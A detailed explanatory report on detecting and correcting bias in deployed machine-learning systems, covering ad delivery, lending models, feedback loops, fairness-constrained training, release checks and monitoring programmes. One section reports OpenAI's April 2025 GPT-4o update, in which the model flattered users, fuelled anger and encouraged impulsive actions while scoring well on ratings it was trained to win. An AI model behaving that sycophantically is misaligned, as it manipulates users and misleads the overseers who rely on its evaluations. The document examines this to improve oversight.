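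The evaluation also criticises the targets. They count impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes. They also give every ad equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% of campaigns accounted for 79% of impressions. Meta could therefore have met an 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the evaluation doesn't show that it did. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) goes further and recommends that platforms ask users which ads about economic opportunities they want, instead of relying on the platforms' own judgements of relevance.

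The settlement ran from 27 June 2022 to 27 June 2026. It no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer, though US housing law still applies. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of changes to company policies, shows that Meta still had special rules for housing, job and financial ads in September 2026, but Meta could keep those rules without correcting ad delivery. The public evidence on the system's performance is older. The Department of Justice's page on the case lists only five reviewer's reports, but the department last updated it in January 2025.

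### Closing a gap by making people worse off

The lender could also narrow the gap between the groups from 15 points to 5 by refusing another 800 people in group A, with no benefit to group B. Researchers call this levelling down.

A correction can unintentionally reduce how many people an ad reaches in every group. In external tests of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. For the hair-product ad, which initially favoured Black users and women, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared in four of six paired tests. Fairness doesn't require these losses, because a simpler method that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost.

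A shield that minimises the number of overrides can also level down. The lender's group B is a quarter the size of group A, so each decision in group B moves that group's approval rate four times as far as a decision in group A moves A's. When group B is worse off, the correction with the fewest overrides is to approve 200 more of its members. But if group B's approval rate were 60% and group A's were 45%, refusing 200 more people in group B would take fewer overrides than approving 800 more in group A. The lender could prevent this by weighting each overturned approval more than four times as heavily as each overturned refusal.

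The lender should also require that no correction lower any group's approval rate below its level before the breach. It should report the number of people approved in each group next to the gap. For ads, the equivalent requirement is that the number of people reached does not fall.

The floor should be based on the period before the breach, because some reductions are legitimate. Suppose a software fault raises group A's approval rate from 60% to 72% while group B's stays at 57%. The gap is 15 points again, but the extra borrowers in group A may be unable to repay. Returning group A's rate to 60% corrects the mistake, while closing the gap by making risky loans to group B would spread it to more people.

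### Correcting systems that produce text

A chat assistant has no cut-off to move. Its operator can change its instructions, filter its answers or steer its internal calculations.

Changing the assistant's instructions is the quickest fix, since it may take only a sentence telling it to give equally full advice to everyone, and it is easy to reverse. But it may correct only the bias that is easy to see. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite research in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet several were more likely to assign writers to low-status jobs or convict them of crimes when the same content was written in African American English. They also cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which training models on human preferences reduced open bias but not this hidden kind.

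That evidence concerns training, but an instruction might well have the same weakness, so the operator should test it both on prompts that state a person's group and on prompts that only imply it. Suppose an instruction reduces the gap in helpful answers from 8 points to 1 when users state their group, but only from 8 to 7 when their dialect implies it. If 90% of users never state their group, the overall gap is still 6.4 points.

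An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks or replaces those that fail. It can stop insults and explicit stereotypes but is poorly suited to catching unequal advice, because each answer may look fine by itself and the bias appears only when someone compares answers across groups. Filters can also create a new gap between groups. If a filter reacts to words common in conversations about group B, and blocks 10% of answers in those conversations but only 2% in conversations about group A, it adds an 8-point gap in refusals. Automated bias detectors may miss it, as they did in the 2026 tests by Kashif and colleagues.

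Steering changes the numbers inside the model while it produces an answer. Developers compare the model's internal state on matched prompts and look for a direction, v, that separates the groups. They then remove some or all of it:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h is the internal state, v has length 1 and α sets the strength, with 0 for no change and 1 for complete removal. Steering can act on hidden bias that an instruction doesn't reach, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model usually lacks. The same direction may also carry information that the assistant needs. Removing everything related to sex could make loan advice more equal and medical advice worse, if the assistant stopped taking pregnancy into account when discussing a drug.

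For most operators, rollback is still the best first response if an earlier version passes the tests. If none does, they can use an instruction as a stopgap. A filter is worth adding when the fault is explicit content, and steering is worth using when the developer has time to test it widely. Whichever they use, operators should measure refusals and the quality of the remaining answers for each group, and rerun their ordinary tests on unrelated tasks.

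### Reviewing decisions from the breach

Containment protects new applicants but does not help those the lender has already refused. If the alarm came after six days and rollback took two more, about 60 people in group B missed out on loans they would normally have got. The model version recorded in the log shows which decisions to review. The review should start with the faulty version's first decision, which may have been made long before the alarm.

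The lender can run all applications refused in that period, from both groups, through the restored version and offer a loan to anyone that version would have approved. Including both groups avoids a separate standard for group B and may find people in group A whom the fault affected. If no earlier version is reliable, reviewers should read the borderline files without seeing the model's original decision. The lender should contact the people concerned without waiting for complaints.

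Some applicants the faulty model refused will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and a late offer won't fully compensate them. The lender should not withdraw loans that the model granted too generously, because those borrowers relied on the decision. It should also record which approvals came from the review, so that it can check whether people the model refused repay their loans.

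## Correcting what the system learns and testing each update

Lowering a cut-off or adding an instruction changes what people receive from a system, but not what the system has learned. If a faulty update has taught the lender's model to underestimate group B, the model will keep giving those applicants low scores, and the correction will have to offset them every month. The next retraining may also reproduce the fault, because the records that caused it are still in the training data.

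Corrected outputs can also become training data, and their effect depends on what the system learns from. The lender's model learns from repayments. If a lower cut-off gives group B 200 extra loans a month and 90% of those borrowers repay, the new records will show that the scores were too low, so the correction helps fix the cause of the gap. Refusing 800 more people in group A would also narrow the gap, but the lender would lose 800 repayment records a month.

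Suppose a recruitment model that learns from past decisions shortlists 45% of group B, and a correction adds 10 points. If the next model trains on the corrected decisions, it will shortlist about 55% before any correction and about 65% after it. If it trains on the original recommendations, it will stay at 45% and need the correction indefinitely. The employer should therefore log the recommendation, the correction and the final decision separately, and test each new model with the correction switched off.

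Even a good response to a prediction can distort the data used for later training. In the earlier hospital example, follow-up appointments cut the share of flagged patients who returned from 60% to 33%. A model that retrains on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 33%. If the hospital flags only patients with an estimated risk above 50%, this group will stop getting appointments and its return rate will go back up to 60%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) counts this among the unsolved problems of maintaining clinical models.

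### Giving rare observations more weight

When a system's decisions determine what it observes, the most direct way to correct the resulting bias is inverse-probability weighting. Each observation counts in proportion to 1 divided by the probability that the system would make it.

The policing urn shows why this works. The officer visits North with probability x, North's share of the balls, and finds a crime there with probability 0.10. South gets the other visits and has a crime rate of 0.11. The average number of new balls per day is therefore

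North: x × 0.10

South: (1 − x) × 0.11

The x and the 1 − x cause the runaway, because they make the records depend on where the officer already goes. If a discovery in North counts as 1/x balls and a discovery in South as 1/(1 − x), they cancel:

North: x × 0.10 × 1/x = 0.10

South: (1 − x) × 0.11 × 1/(1 − x) = 0.11

North's expected share of new balls is now 0.10 / 0.21, or 47.6%, whatever the current split, so the urn moves towards the fair share.

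Ensign and colleagues get the same ratio by discarding records. After each discovery, the software draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. It therefore keeps a discovery in North with probability 1 − x and one in South with probability x. If police visit one district 90% of the time, the software drops 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in the other district. In simulations with the Oakland data, the corrected urn settled near the right split. The filter changes only the inputs, so the researchers could apply it to PredPol without altering the program. PredPol's allocations then fluctuated around the right split, but were still noisy.

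Discarding records wastes data. With equal crime rates and a 90:10 split of patrols, the filter discards 82% of all discoveries. Neither method helps if officers are better at finding crime in one district than in the other, because the chance that a crime is recorded then depends on more than the chance of a visit.

The lender can apply the same weights to its random sample of loans. If it approves a random 5% of the applicants its model would refuse, each of those loans counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times. Training then minimises

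Σ ℓ(i) / p(i)

where ℓ(i) is the model's error on borrower i and p(i) is the chance that the lender would approve that borrower. Ordinary approvals have a p of 1 and count once.

The weights make the data representative but much less precise. In one month, group B has 1,140 ordinary loans, of which 90% are good, and 43 random ones, of which about 40% are good. The last column below shows how many equally weighted records would be about as informative. This number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

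| Weight on each random loan | Estimated share of group B who would repay | Equivalent number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 88% | 1,183 |
| 10 (a cap on the weights) | 76% | 453 |
| 20 (full correction) | 68.5% (the true share) | 218 |

With full weights, one extra default among the 43 random loans lowers the estimate by a percentage point. The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 2 if the lender knew the outcome for all 2,000 applicants. Capping the weights reduces this noise but brings back part of the bias. Pooling a year of random loans is better if the population is fairly stable, since it cuts the margin to about 2 points.

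Weights matter most when a model is too simple to fit every kind of applicant well. Without weights, such a model fits the people the lender usually approves at the expense of the others. But no weight can represent people the lender would never approve, because their p is zero.

Lenders that don't grant some loans at random often use reject inference instead. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi and Lessmann, 2024) develops a version that adds inferred labels for selected refusals, and concludes that the approach has only modest potential. Correcting how they evaluated models was more promising. Using a corrected evaluation to choose the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8% in their results. So a lender should correct its tests for missing outcomes even if it doesn't change its training method.

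### Exploration and who pays for it

Approving someone partly to learn whether they will repay is a form of exploration, and it can be expensive. If the lender gains €300 per repaid loan and loses €1,700 per default, lending to a random refused applicant with a 40% chance of repaying costs €900 on average. The 203 random loans would cost about €183,000 a month, nearly a third of the €594,000 that the ordinary loans earn. Lending to an applicant with a score between 80% and 85% costs only about €50, so it makes sense to sample mostly from just below the cut-off, with a few loans further down in case the model is badly wrong there.

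Exploratory lending also harms borrowers who default. If the lender approves 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse in each group, about 96 people in group A and 26 in group B will default each month, or 1.2% and 1.3% of applicants. But the lender would learn far less about group B, which receives fewer of these loans. Splitting the 203 loans equally would give similarly precise estimates for both groups, with about 61 defaults in each. Because group B is smaller, those defaults would affect 3% of its applicants, compared with 0.8% of group A's.

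*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites theoretical work that found the same tension, with the burden of exploration falling unfairly on one part of the population. That burden could increase when the system learned about the group together with a majority, although the extra data sped up learning overall.

Baek (2021) proves in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that policies which minimise the total loss from exploration divide that loss least fairly, because they shift it onto the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. Baek proposes a method from bargaining theory that chooses the division with the largest product of the groups' gains, so divisions that leave a group with almost nothing score badly. In the paper's analysis, which includes a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, this method increases the total loss only slightly.

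The lender could cap the number of exploratory loans for each group. Forgiving the remaining debt after a default would move more of the cost to the lender, though announcing this beforehand might change who repays.

### Fresh human data

Systems that train on their own outputs also need data they did not produce. A developer can calculate how much from the limit that Taori and Hashimoto derived for photo tagging. If each model adds 2 points of error and the developer wants to keep the total within 5, then (m + k) / m can be at most 2.5, where m is the number of human labels in each new batch and k is the number of model labels. At least 40% of each batch must therefore have human labels. With 4,000 model labels per round, that means about 2,700 human ones.

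The developer also has to know which labels came from humans. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations so they could avoid training on their own systems' output. In the lender's case, the loans made at random serve the same purpose as fresh human labels, because the model didn't choose those borrowers.

Keeping old data is less reliable than adding new human data. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) used GPT-2 to test data preservation, data accumulation and deliberate overfitting. Bias kept growing even when these methods prevented model collapse, a general decline in quality.

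Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, also accounted for the fact that people stop using real services when the model serves them badly. In one of their three tasks, language models continued news articles. The first training set had 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones, and the left-leaning share shrank each round to imitate departing users. The researchers then had the model continue a balanced set of 1,000 test articles and used a classifier to count the continuations that leaned right. For an unbiased model, about 50% would lean right.

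The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each round of training started from the previous round's model in the "continued" columns and from the base model in the "restarted" columns.

| Round | Model text, continued | Model text, restarted | Human text, continued | Human text, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 1 | 63.3% | 62.2% | 57.3% | 56.4% |
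| 2 | 68.1% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 64.9% | 59.8% | 60.9% |

In the human-text columns, the changing mix of articles alone raised the score to about 60%. By round three, training on the model's own writing had added about 12 points when training continued and 4 points when it restarted. Accumulating all earlier data slowed the growth of bias on the news task but did not reverse it. On a task about preferences for factual over creative answers, accumulation worked almost as well as using real data.

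The third task compared accuracy on easy and hard maths problems. The gap narrowed over the rounds, but overall accuracy also fell, so this was closer to levelling down than a gain in fairness.

Wang and colleagues' own remedy selects the training text more carefully. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and a formula scores them:

score = 1 × quality + 3 × agreement

Quality is scored from 0 to 1. Agreement is +1 if the answer is similar enough to the original human continuation and −1 if it isn't, so a clumsy answer that agrees always scores higher than a fluent one that doesn't. The method also takes more examples from the disadvantaged group. It reduced bias more than four alternatives on the news task and came second to accumulation on the other preference task.

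This method is of limited use because it needs a human text for comparison, and a live service rarely has one for a new request. Wang and colleagues also warn that badly designed rules could introduce new bias. They set the rate at which users left in their experiments, so the results don't show how quickly real users would leave.

### Restarting from a fixed model

In experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting every round from the same base model mostly prevented runaway effects in preference training, though it can't remove a bias that is already in the training data. Restarting also helps preserve general ability. After five rounds in the biography experiments by Proskurina and colleagues, the seeded version scored 39.1% on general knowledge with restarts and 32.1% without them, and the few-shot version scored 37.3% with restarts and 24.6% without them.

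A restart is therefore a good default for a chat assistant that learns from ratings, but it also needs clean data. It would change nothing for the lender, which already trains a new model every month.

To restart from the base model, the operator has to keep that model and enough earlier data to teach the new version what the old one had learned. Wang and colleagues point out that expired licences or users' deletion requests can make this impossible. The base model must also pass the fairness tests, or every restart will bring back the same fault.

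### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can also make fairness part of the training goal:

minimise L(θ), subject to |gap(θ)| ≤ ε

where L(θ) is the model's total error and ε the largest gap the developer will accept. In practice, the training program often minimises L(θ) + μ(|gap(θ)| − ε) and raises the penalty μ for as long as the gap is too large. This usually does less damage than moving a cut-off afterwards, because the model can adjust all its parameters to meet the limit at the lowest cost in accuracy.

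A fairness constraint can fail when the outcome data used to enforce it are wrong. Suppose the lender requires equal opportunity and uses a second model to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid. The model correctly estimates that 40% of those refused in group A would have repaid, but it estimates 30% for group B when the true figure is 50%. The training program will then calculate that the lender refuses 22.9% of good borrowers in group A and 20.1% in group B, so group B seems slightly better off. The lender actually refuses 29.5% of good borrowers in group B.

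*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that such simple solutions don't guarantee fairness. The paper splits the true measure into the part that can be calculated from the data and the error from predicted labels, then uses the predictor's confidence to derive conditions under which the true measure also meets the limit. In partly simulated tests, its method performed about as well as one that had every true outcome. The lender would still need to check the predictor against its random loans, since a predictor can be highly confident but wrong about people missing from its data.

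The lender should also train to a tighter limit than it promises, perhaps 3 points instead of 5, because next month's applicants will differ from those in the training data.

### Ten years of updates to surgical models

Most routine updates aim to restore overall performance, and their effect on groups is hard to predict. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2013 and 2023. They built three models to estimate a patient's risk of death, unplanned readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and did not use race as an input.

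The researchers trained the models on cases from 2013, then compared a fixed version of each with an updated version over the following ten years. They updated the second version when a variant of the ADWIN drift detector found that calibration had worsened across all patients. Another procedure chose the mildest adequate change, from leaving the model alone to adjusting its probabilities along a curve. These updates recalibrated the predictions without rebuilding the trees. The mortality model was updated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

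Every quarter, the researchers compared results for women and men and for Black and White patients. From the start, the readmission model's detection rate for patients who returned was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the pneumonia model had a similar gap of 18 points. However, all three models were more accurate overall for women.

| Gap | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
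| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Stayed wide, though accuracy improved for both groups |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
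| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed as predictions for men got worse | Wider than in the fixed model in later years |

In the last row, updating improved calibration for both sexes but helped men more, so the gap between them was wider than with the fixed model. An operator who looked only at the gap would have preferred the fixed model, which had become less reliable for men. Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and calibration, but the share of actual readmissions it detected fell below its starting level.

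Davis and colleagues call the work exploratory. They tested many trends without a full correction for multiple comparisons, and the groups of women were small in some quarters. The study covers recalibration, and retraining a whole model might change the gaps more. But the study is good evidence that restoring overall performance doesn't reliably restore fairness, even in a large and well-documented population.

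### Why the larger group dominates an update

Davis and colleagues think the result for pneumonia calibration probably reflects the sizes of the groups, with 1,580,989 cases involving men and 158,677 involving women. A simplified update shows how this works. Suppose it shifts every prediction by the same amount, a, and chooses a to minimise the total squared error:

N(m)(a − s(m))² + N(w)(a − s(w))²

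Here N(m) and N(w) are the numbers of men and women, and s(m) and s(w) are the shifts that would correct each group's predictions. The best a is the average of the two shifts, weighted by group size. If predictions for men are 2 points too high and those for women are correct, the update lowers every prediction by 1.8 points. This reduces the error for men from 2 points to 0.2 but increases the error for women from 0 to 1.8.

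Group size also affects when an update happens. If women made up less than a tenth of patients and predictions for them became 5 points too high while those for men stayed correct, the average error across all patients would be less than half a point. An alarm based on overall calibration might never trigger an update.

Weighting the groups equally would lower predictions by 1 point and leave both sexes with an error of 1 point. A separate shift for each sex would correct both errors, but the system would need to use each person's sex to make predictions. That may be acceptable in medicine but illegal in lending. It is often better to find out what changed for the men, such as a new type of operation, and add that to the model's inputs.

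### A release check with numbers

An update can help one group and harm another, so each new model must pass a release check before it replaces the current one. The lender can run the check in three stages, each closer to real use than the last.

Testing starts with a replay, in which the new and current models score the same stored applications. These must not include any that the new model trained on. A replay takes few resources and harms nobody, but it can't reveal a fault in today's data feed. Next comes a shadow run, in which the new model scores live applications for a week or two while the current model still makes the decisions. This would catch a feed that had begun to send income in a different format.

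In a staged release, the new model then decides a small random share of real cases. At 5%, it would handle 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B in a month, so the margin of error on the gap in approval rates would be about 11 percentage points. The early stages can therefore catch only severe faults in approval rates. They are more useful for detecting effects that appear only when people respond to the decisions, such as loan officers overriding the new model more often for one group.

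The statistical test belongs in the replay, where both models score the same people. The lender should ask the new model to show that it is not worse for any group by more than a set margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Let d be the new model's approval rate for a group minus the current model's, n the number of stored cases, q the share of cases on which the models disagree, and M the margin. The group passes if

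d − 1.645 × √(q/n) > −M

The 1.645 gives a model that is worse by the full margin a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose M is 2 percentage points, which for group B means 40 loans a month, and the old and new models disagree on 5% of cases. With 2,000 stored applications from group B, the new model passes if it approves at most 23 fewer people than the old one. An update that doesn't change group B's true approval rate has only a 1% chance of failing.

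Subgroups are harder to check. The table shows how often the check would wrongly block an update that changes no group's approval rate, assuming that results for different subgroups are independent.

| Stored cases per subgroup | Lowest change that passes | Wrongly blocked, one subgroup | Wrongly blocked, ten subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one month) | +0.6 points | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 600 (three months) | −0.5 points | 29% | 97% |
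| 2,400 (twelve months) | −1.2 points | 0.3% | 3% |

With one month of data, a subgroup passes only if its approval rate goes up. The usual correction for multiple tests would make passing even harder, because it requires stronger evidence from each test. It is also unnecessary, because an update must pass in every group. An update that seriously harms any one group therefore has at most a 5% chance of release, however many groups the lender tests. To wrongly block fewer updates, the lender can test on more stored cases by replaying a full year of applications. If a subgroup is still too small, the lender can choose to block an update only if there is clear evidence that it harms that subgroup, and record the subgroup as unresolved.

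Small losses can also add up over repeated releases. An update that cuts group B's approval rate by 1 point has nearly a two-in-three chance of passing. If this happened every month, group B could lose 12 points in a year without a single failed check. The lender should therefore compare each new model with a fixed reference version as well as the current one. It also has to check the gap between the groups' approval rates, because an update that raised group A's rate to 66% and left group B's at 57% would pass the non-inferiority test while breaching the 5-point limit.

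Davis, Walsh and Matheny observe that existing methods for choosing between updates test for statistically significant differences, which may not be clinically meaningful. Setting the margin in terms of people affected helps avoid this problem. They also note that retraining may do no better than recalibration, so the lender should include a recalibrated version of the current model as a candidate.

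A failed check should lead to a review, not automatic rejection, because the current model may have been too lenient, or delaying the update may do more harm than releasing it. If a regulator can approve planned updates in advance, the lender should include the margins in the plan.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

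The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of each change.

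The model went through a process much like the lender's release check. It generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the model because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

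The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn more of. A high score could mean either that the answers were better or that the model had become better at pleasing people. Testing with more users would have made the score more precise, but it would not have shown which explanation was right. Every release check should therefore include some measures that were not used in training.

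User ratings could hide a gap between groups in the same way that they can hide sycophancy. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the ratings for a chat assistant and group B the rest. If an update raises group A's approval by 4 points and lowers group B's by 6, overall approval rises by 2 points and the update looks like an improvement. Separate figures for each group would reveal the drop, but they would not reveal worse advice that users in group B liked, such as encouragement to take out a loan they couldn't afford.

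No list of tests can cover every behaviour, so the people who try out a new model need the authority to delay it when something seems wrong, even if they can't yet measure the problem. OpenAI said it would block launches on such grounds in future, even when A/B tests looked good, and add sycophancy tests to its release process. The lender could have staff read a random sample of decisions from each group before every release, and add a test for each new kind of fault they find.

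## Making bias checks part of a reliability programme

A lender with a good bias monitor and a sound release check can still harm applicants for months if nobody responds to the alarms. Reliability engineers guard against this with routines: a hazard analysis before launch, measurable targets while the service runs, someone on duty for alarms, a review after each incident, and control over every change. Most of these can cover bias with little adaptation. Error budgets, which allow a service a certain amount of failure, are harder to adapt.

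### A failure analysis for the lender

Engineers often write a hazard analysis as a table called a failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a system could fail and answer the same questions about each one. One row of the lender's table, turned on its side, might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | A retrained model approves 45% of group B instead of 57%. |
| Cause | A few early defaults lower the model's estimates for group B, and the lender then grants too few loans to correct them. |
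| Effect | About eight people a day miss out on loans. The lender also gets 240 fewer repayment records a month from group B. |
| Severity | 8 out of 10. Applicants may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher cost, and the refusals may be illegal. |
| Detection | The replay should block the model before release. If staff skip it, the betting monitor takes about nine days. |
| Action | Pause learning, roll back and review every refusal since the release. |

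The traditional method scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and deals with the failures with the highest results first. This works badly for bias. If the lender scores this failure 8 × 4 × 5, the result is 160, but a spelling mistake in the approval letters, at 2 × 10 × 9, gets 180 and would come first. Any failure with a high severity score needs an action, however unlikely it seems.

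Each named subgroup should have its own row, because the monitor can take weeks to detect even a very large gap in a small subgroup.

### Targets, alarms and people on duty

A service-level objective is a measurable target for a service, with the period over which it must be met. The lender could set several for its bias checks:

- The log contains at least 99.9% of each month's decisions, with the model version.
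- Staff answer every bias alarm within one working day.
- Over a year, the monitor detects 95% of test breaches of 15 points within three weeks.

The first target is strict because a few missing records can reverse the result. If a fault loses 200 records a month, only 2% of the total, and all of them are refusals in group B, the group's approval rate will appear to be 63% instead of 57%, putting it above group A's.

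Reliability teams separate alarms that wake someone at night from those that can wait until morning. The lender's alarm can wait until morning because eight people a day are losing loans, but over a weekend another 16 would lose theirs. It makes sense to have an engineer on duty at weekends who can pause learning and roll back the model. A chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users needs a faster response, which is why OpenAI was changing GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night.

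The engineer also needs written instructions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Should bias have an error budget?

An online service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for 43 minutes in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance its error budget. Developers can release changes freely until the service uses up the budget, and then releases stop until reliability recovers. This rule settles in advance the argument between people who want new features and people who want stability.

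If the lender copied the idea directly, its rule would be indefensible because it would permit some discrimination. A rule that required the gap to stay within the limit in only eleven months out of twelve would let the lender have a 15-point gap for one month a year, and 240 people in group B would miss out on loans as a result.

One reply is to budget for weaknesses in the programme itself. The law and the 5-point limit still apply without exception, so any confirmed breach stops updates at once. The lender might start each quarter with ten credits and deduct one for each day the monitor is down, three for each alarm that staff answer late, and five if the three-month gap rises above 4 percentage points. When no credits remain, routine updates stop until the next quarter. If the true gap stayed at 3 points, chance alone would trigger the five-credit deduction in about one in twelve quarters,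 but that deduction can't stop updates by itself.

The permitted false alarm rate is also a budget, and it limits how often the lender can safely update. With twelve releases a year, the monitor's alarm threshold is 480, and it needs about 610 applicants from group B to detect a fall to 45%. With weekly releases, the threshold would be 2,080 and detection would take about 760 applicants. Only about 460 members of group B apply each week, so the next model would usually arrive before the alarm. The lender could release about every two weeks at most and still expect this monitor to detect a 15-point gap before the next release.

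The reply is weaker than it sounds, because an absolute limit only governs breaches the lender detects. In the nine days before an alarm, about 74 people would miss out on loans, and a smaller breach could go undetected for months. By choosing this monitor, the lender has accepted some undetected harm, regardless of its policy. The 5-point limit also isn't the legal limit, so a lender with all ten credits may still be breaking the law.

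A budget also affects how people behave. Staff who lose credits for late responses may be tempted to make alarms less frequent, so false alarms should not reduce their credits, and a different team should keep the count. A freeze on updates can also keep a biased model in service, so repairs need an exemption, but developers can describe almost any update as a repair. The budget is still useful for slowing updates, as long as nobody cites it as evidence that the lender is fair.

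### Who may pause learning and who owns the limit

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers a model for dividing up the work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. It doesn't apply to the lender's credit model, but the same division would suit it:

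| Responsibility | Who has it at the lender | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Head of lending | Owns the tolerance, answers for any breach and approves releases |
| Support and monitoring | Monitoring team, including the duty engineer | Runs the log and the monitor, and can pause learning or roll back |
| Assurance | Internal audit | Tests the monitor with known bias and reports directly to the board |
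| Oversight | The board's risk committee | Approves any change to the tolerance or to the accepted justifications |

The duty engineer should be able to pause learning without anyone else's approval, because an unnecessary pause does the lender little harm, and eight people are harmed each day that a needed pause is delayed. Restarting learning should require the agreement of both the monitoring team and the head of lending.

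The head of lending should not be able to loosen the tolerance alone, because a looser limit would make their own job easier. A small firm may have to combine some of these roles, but whoever built the model should not test its monitor. The code also requires providers to give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power, without which the duty engineer could not use their authority in practice.

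### Testing the monitor with known bias

If a monitor raises no alarm, either the system is within its limit or the monitor isn't working. Software can catch some faults by itself. For example, Baumeister and colleagues designed FairMon to reject any probability outside the range from 0 to 1, so that an impossible value can't distort the gap unnoticed. But most faults produce plausible figures, so internal audit should create a breach and see whether the monitor finds it:

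1. Copy last month's decision log.
2. In the copy, change 240 randomly chosen approvals in group B to refusals, which lowers the group's approval rate from 57% to 45%.
3. Feed the copy through the monitor in the original order and record when the alarm sounds.
4. Repeat the test with different random choices.

The auditors must keep the altered copies out of the training data, and they should never alter a real applicant's decision.

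A detection delay of nine days is an average, and roughly one such breach in seven would take more than two weeks to detect. Even if the monitor detects 20 out of 20 independent test breaches, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. To support a false alarm rate of 5% a year, the auditors would need about 60 simulated years without an alarm, each with a gap of exactly 5 points.

They should also try subtler faults, such as lost records, swapped group labels, or a breach against a subgroup that leaves group B's total unchanged. At least one test a year should be unannounced and go all the way to the duty engineer, to check that alarms aren't being sent to someone who has left the company.

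### Controlling changes and reviewing incidents

Change control means that nobody alters the system without a record, a test and an approval. For bias, it has to cover anything that can affect decisions or how the lender measures them, including the cut-off, the data feeds, the fallback rule, the source of group labels and the alarm threshold. Otherwise someone could stop a series of alarms by changing a single number, such as the alarm threshold.

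US medical device makers can get approval for some changes in advance. Since 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application. The FDA's 2024 guidance recommends what a plan for an AI device should contain, but it is not legally binding.

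The lender could write a similar plan. It might cover monthly retraining on the same kinds of data, provided no group's approval rate falls by more than 2 points. A new data source, or a switch to learning after every case, would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

After an incident, reviewers investigate how the fault arose and why the earlier checks missed it. They should look beyond the model, as an example in a 2022 paper by Davis and colleagues on maintaining clinical models shows. Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a model to identify patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. For about a year, the hospital had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped, and the median afterwards was 136, because the hospital had started to use the model for a much broader population. Among the original patients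 the median was still 22, so the model hadn't deteriorated.

Reliability teams usually avoid blaming individuals in these reviews, since people who fear punishment hide mistakes. That makes sense for an engineer who misread a plot, but it should not protect a manager who knew about a breach and left the model running.

### What EU law will require

The AI Act contains the main binding rules for the lender's programme. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes these duties for high-risk systems:

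| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | Log events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring. |
| 17 | Keep written procedures for changes and tests, and define the responsibilities of management and staff. |
| 20 | Immediately correct, disable or withdraw a system if there is reason to think it breaks the Act. |
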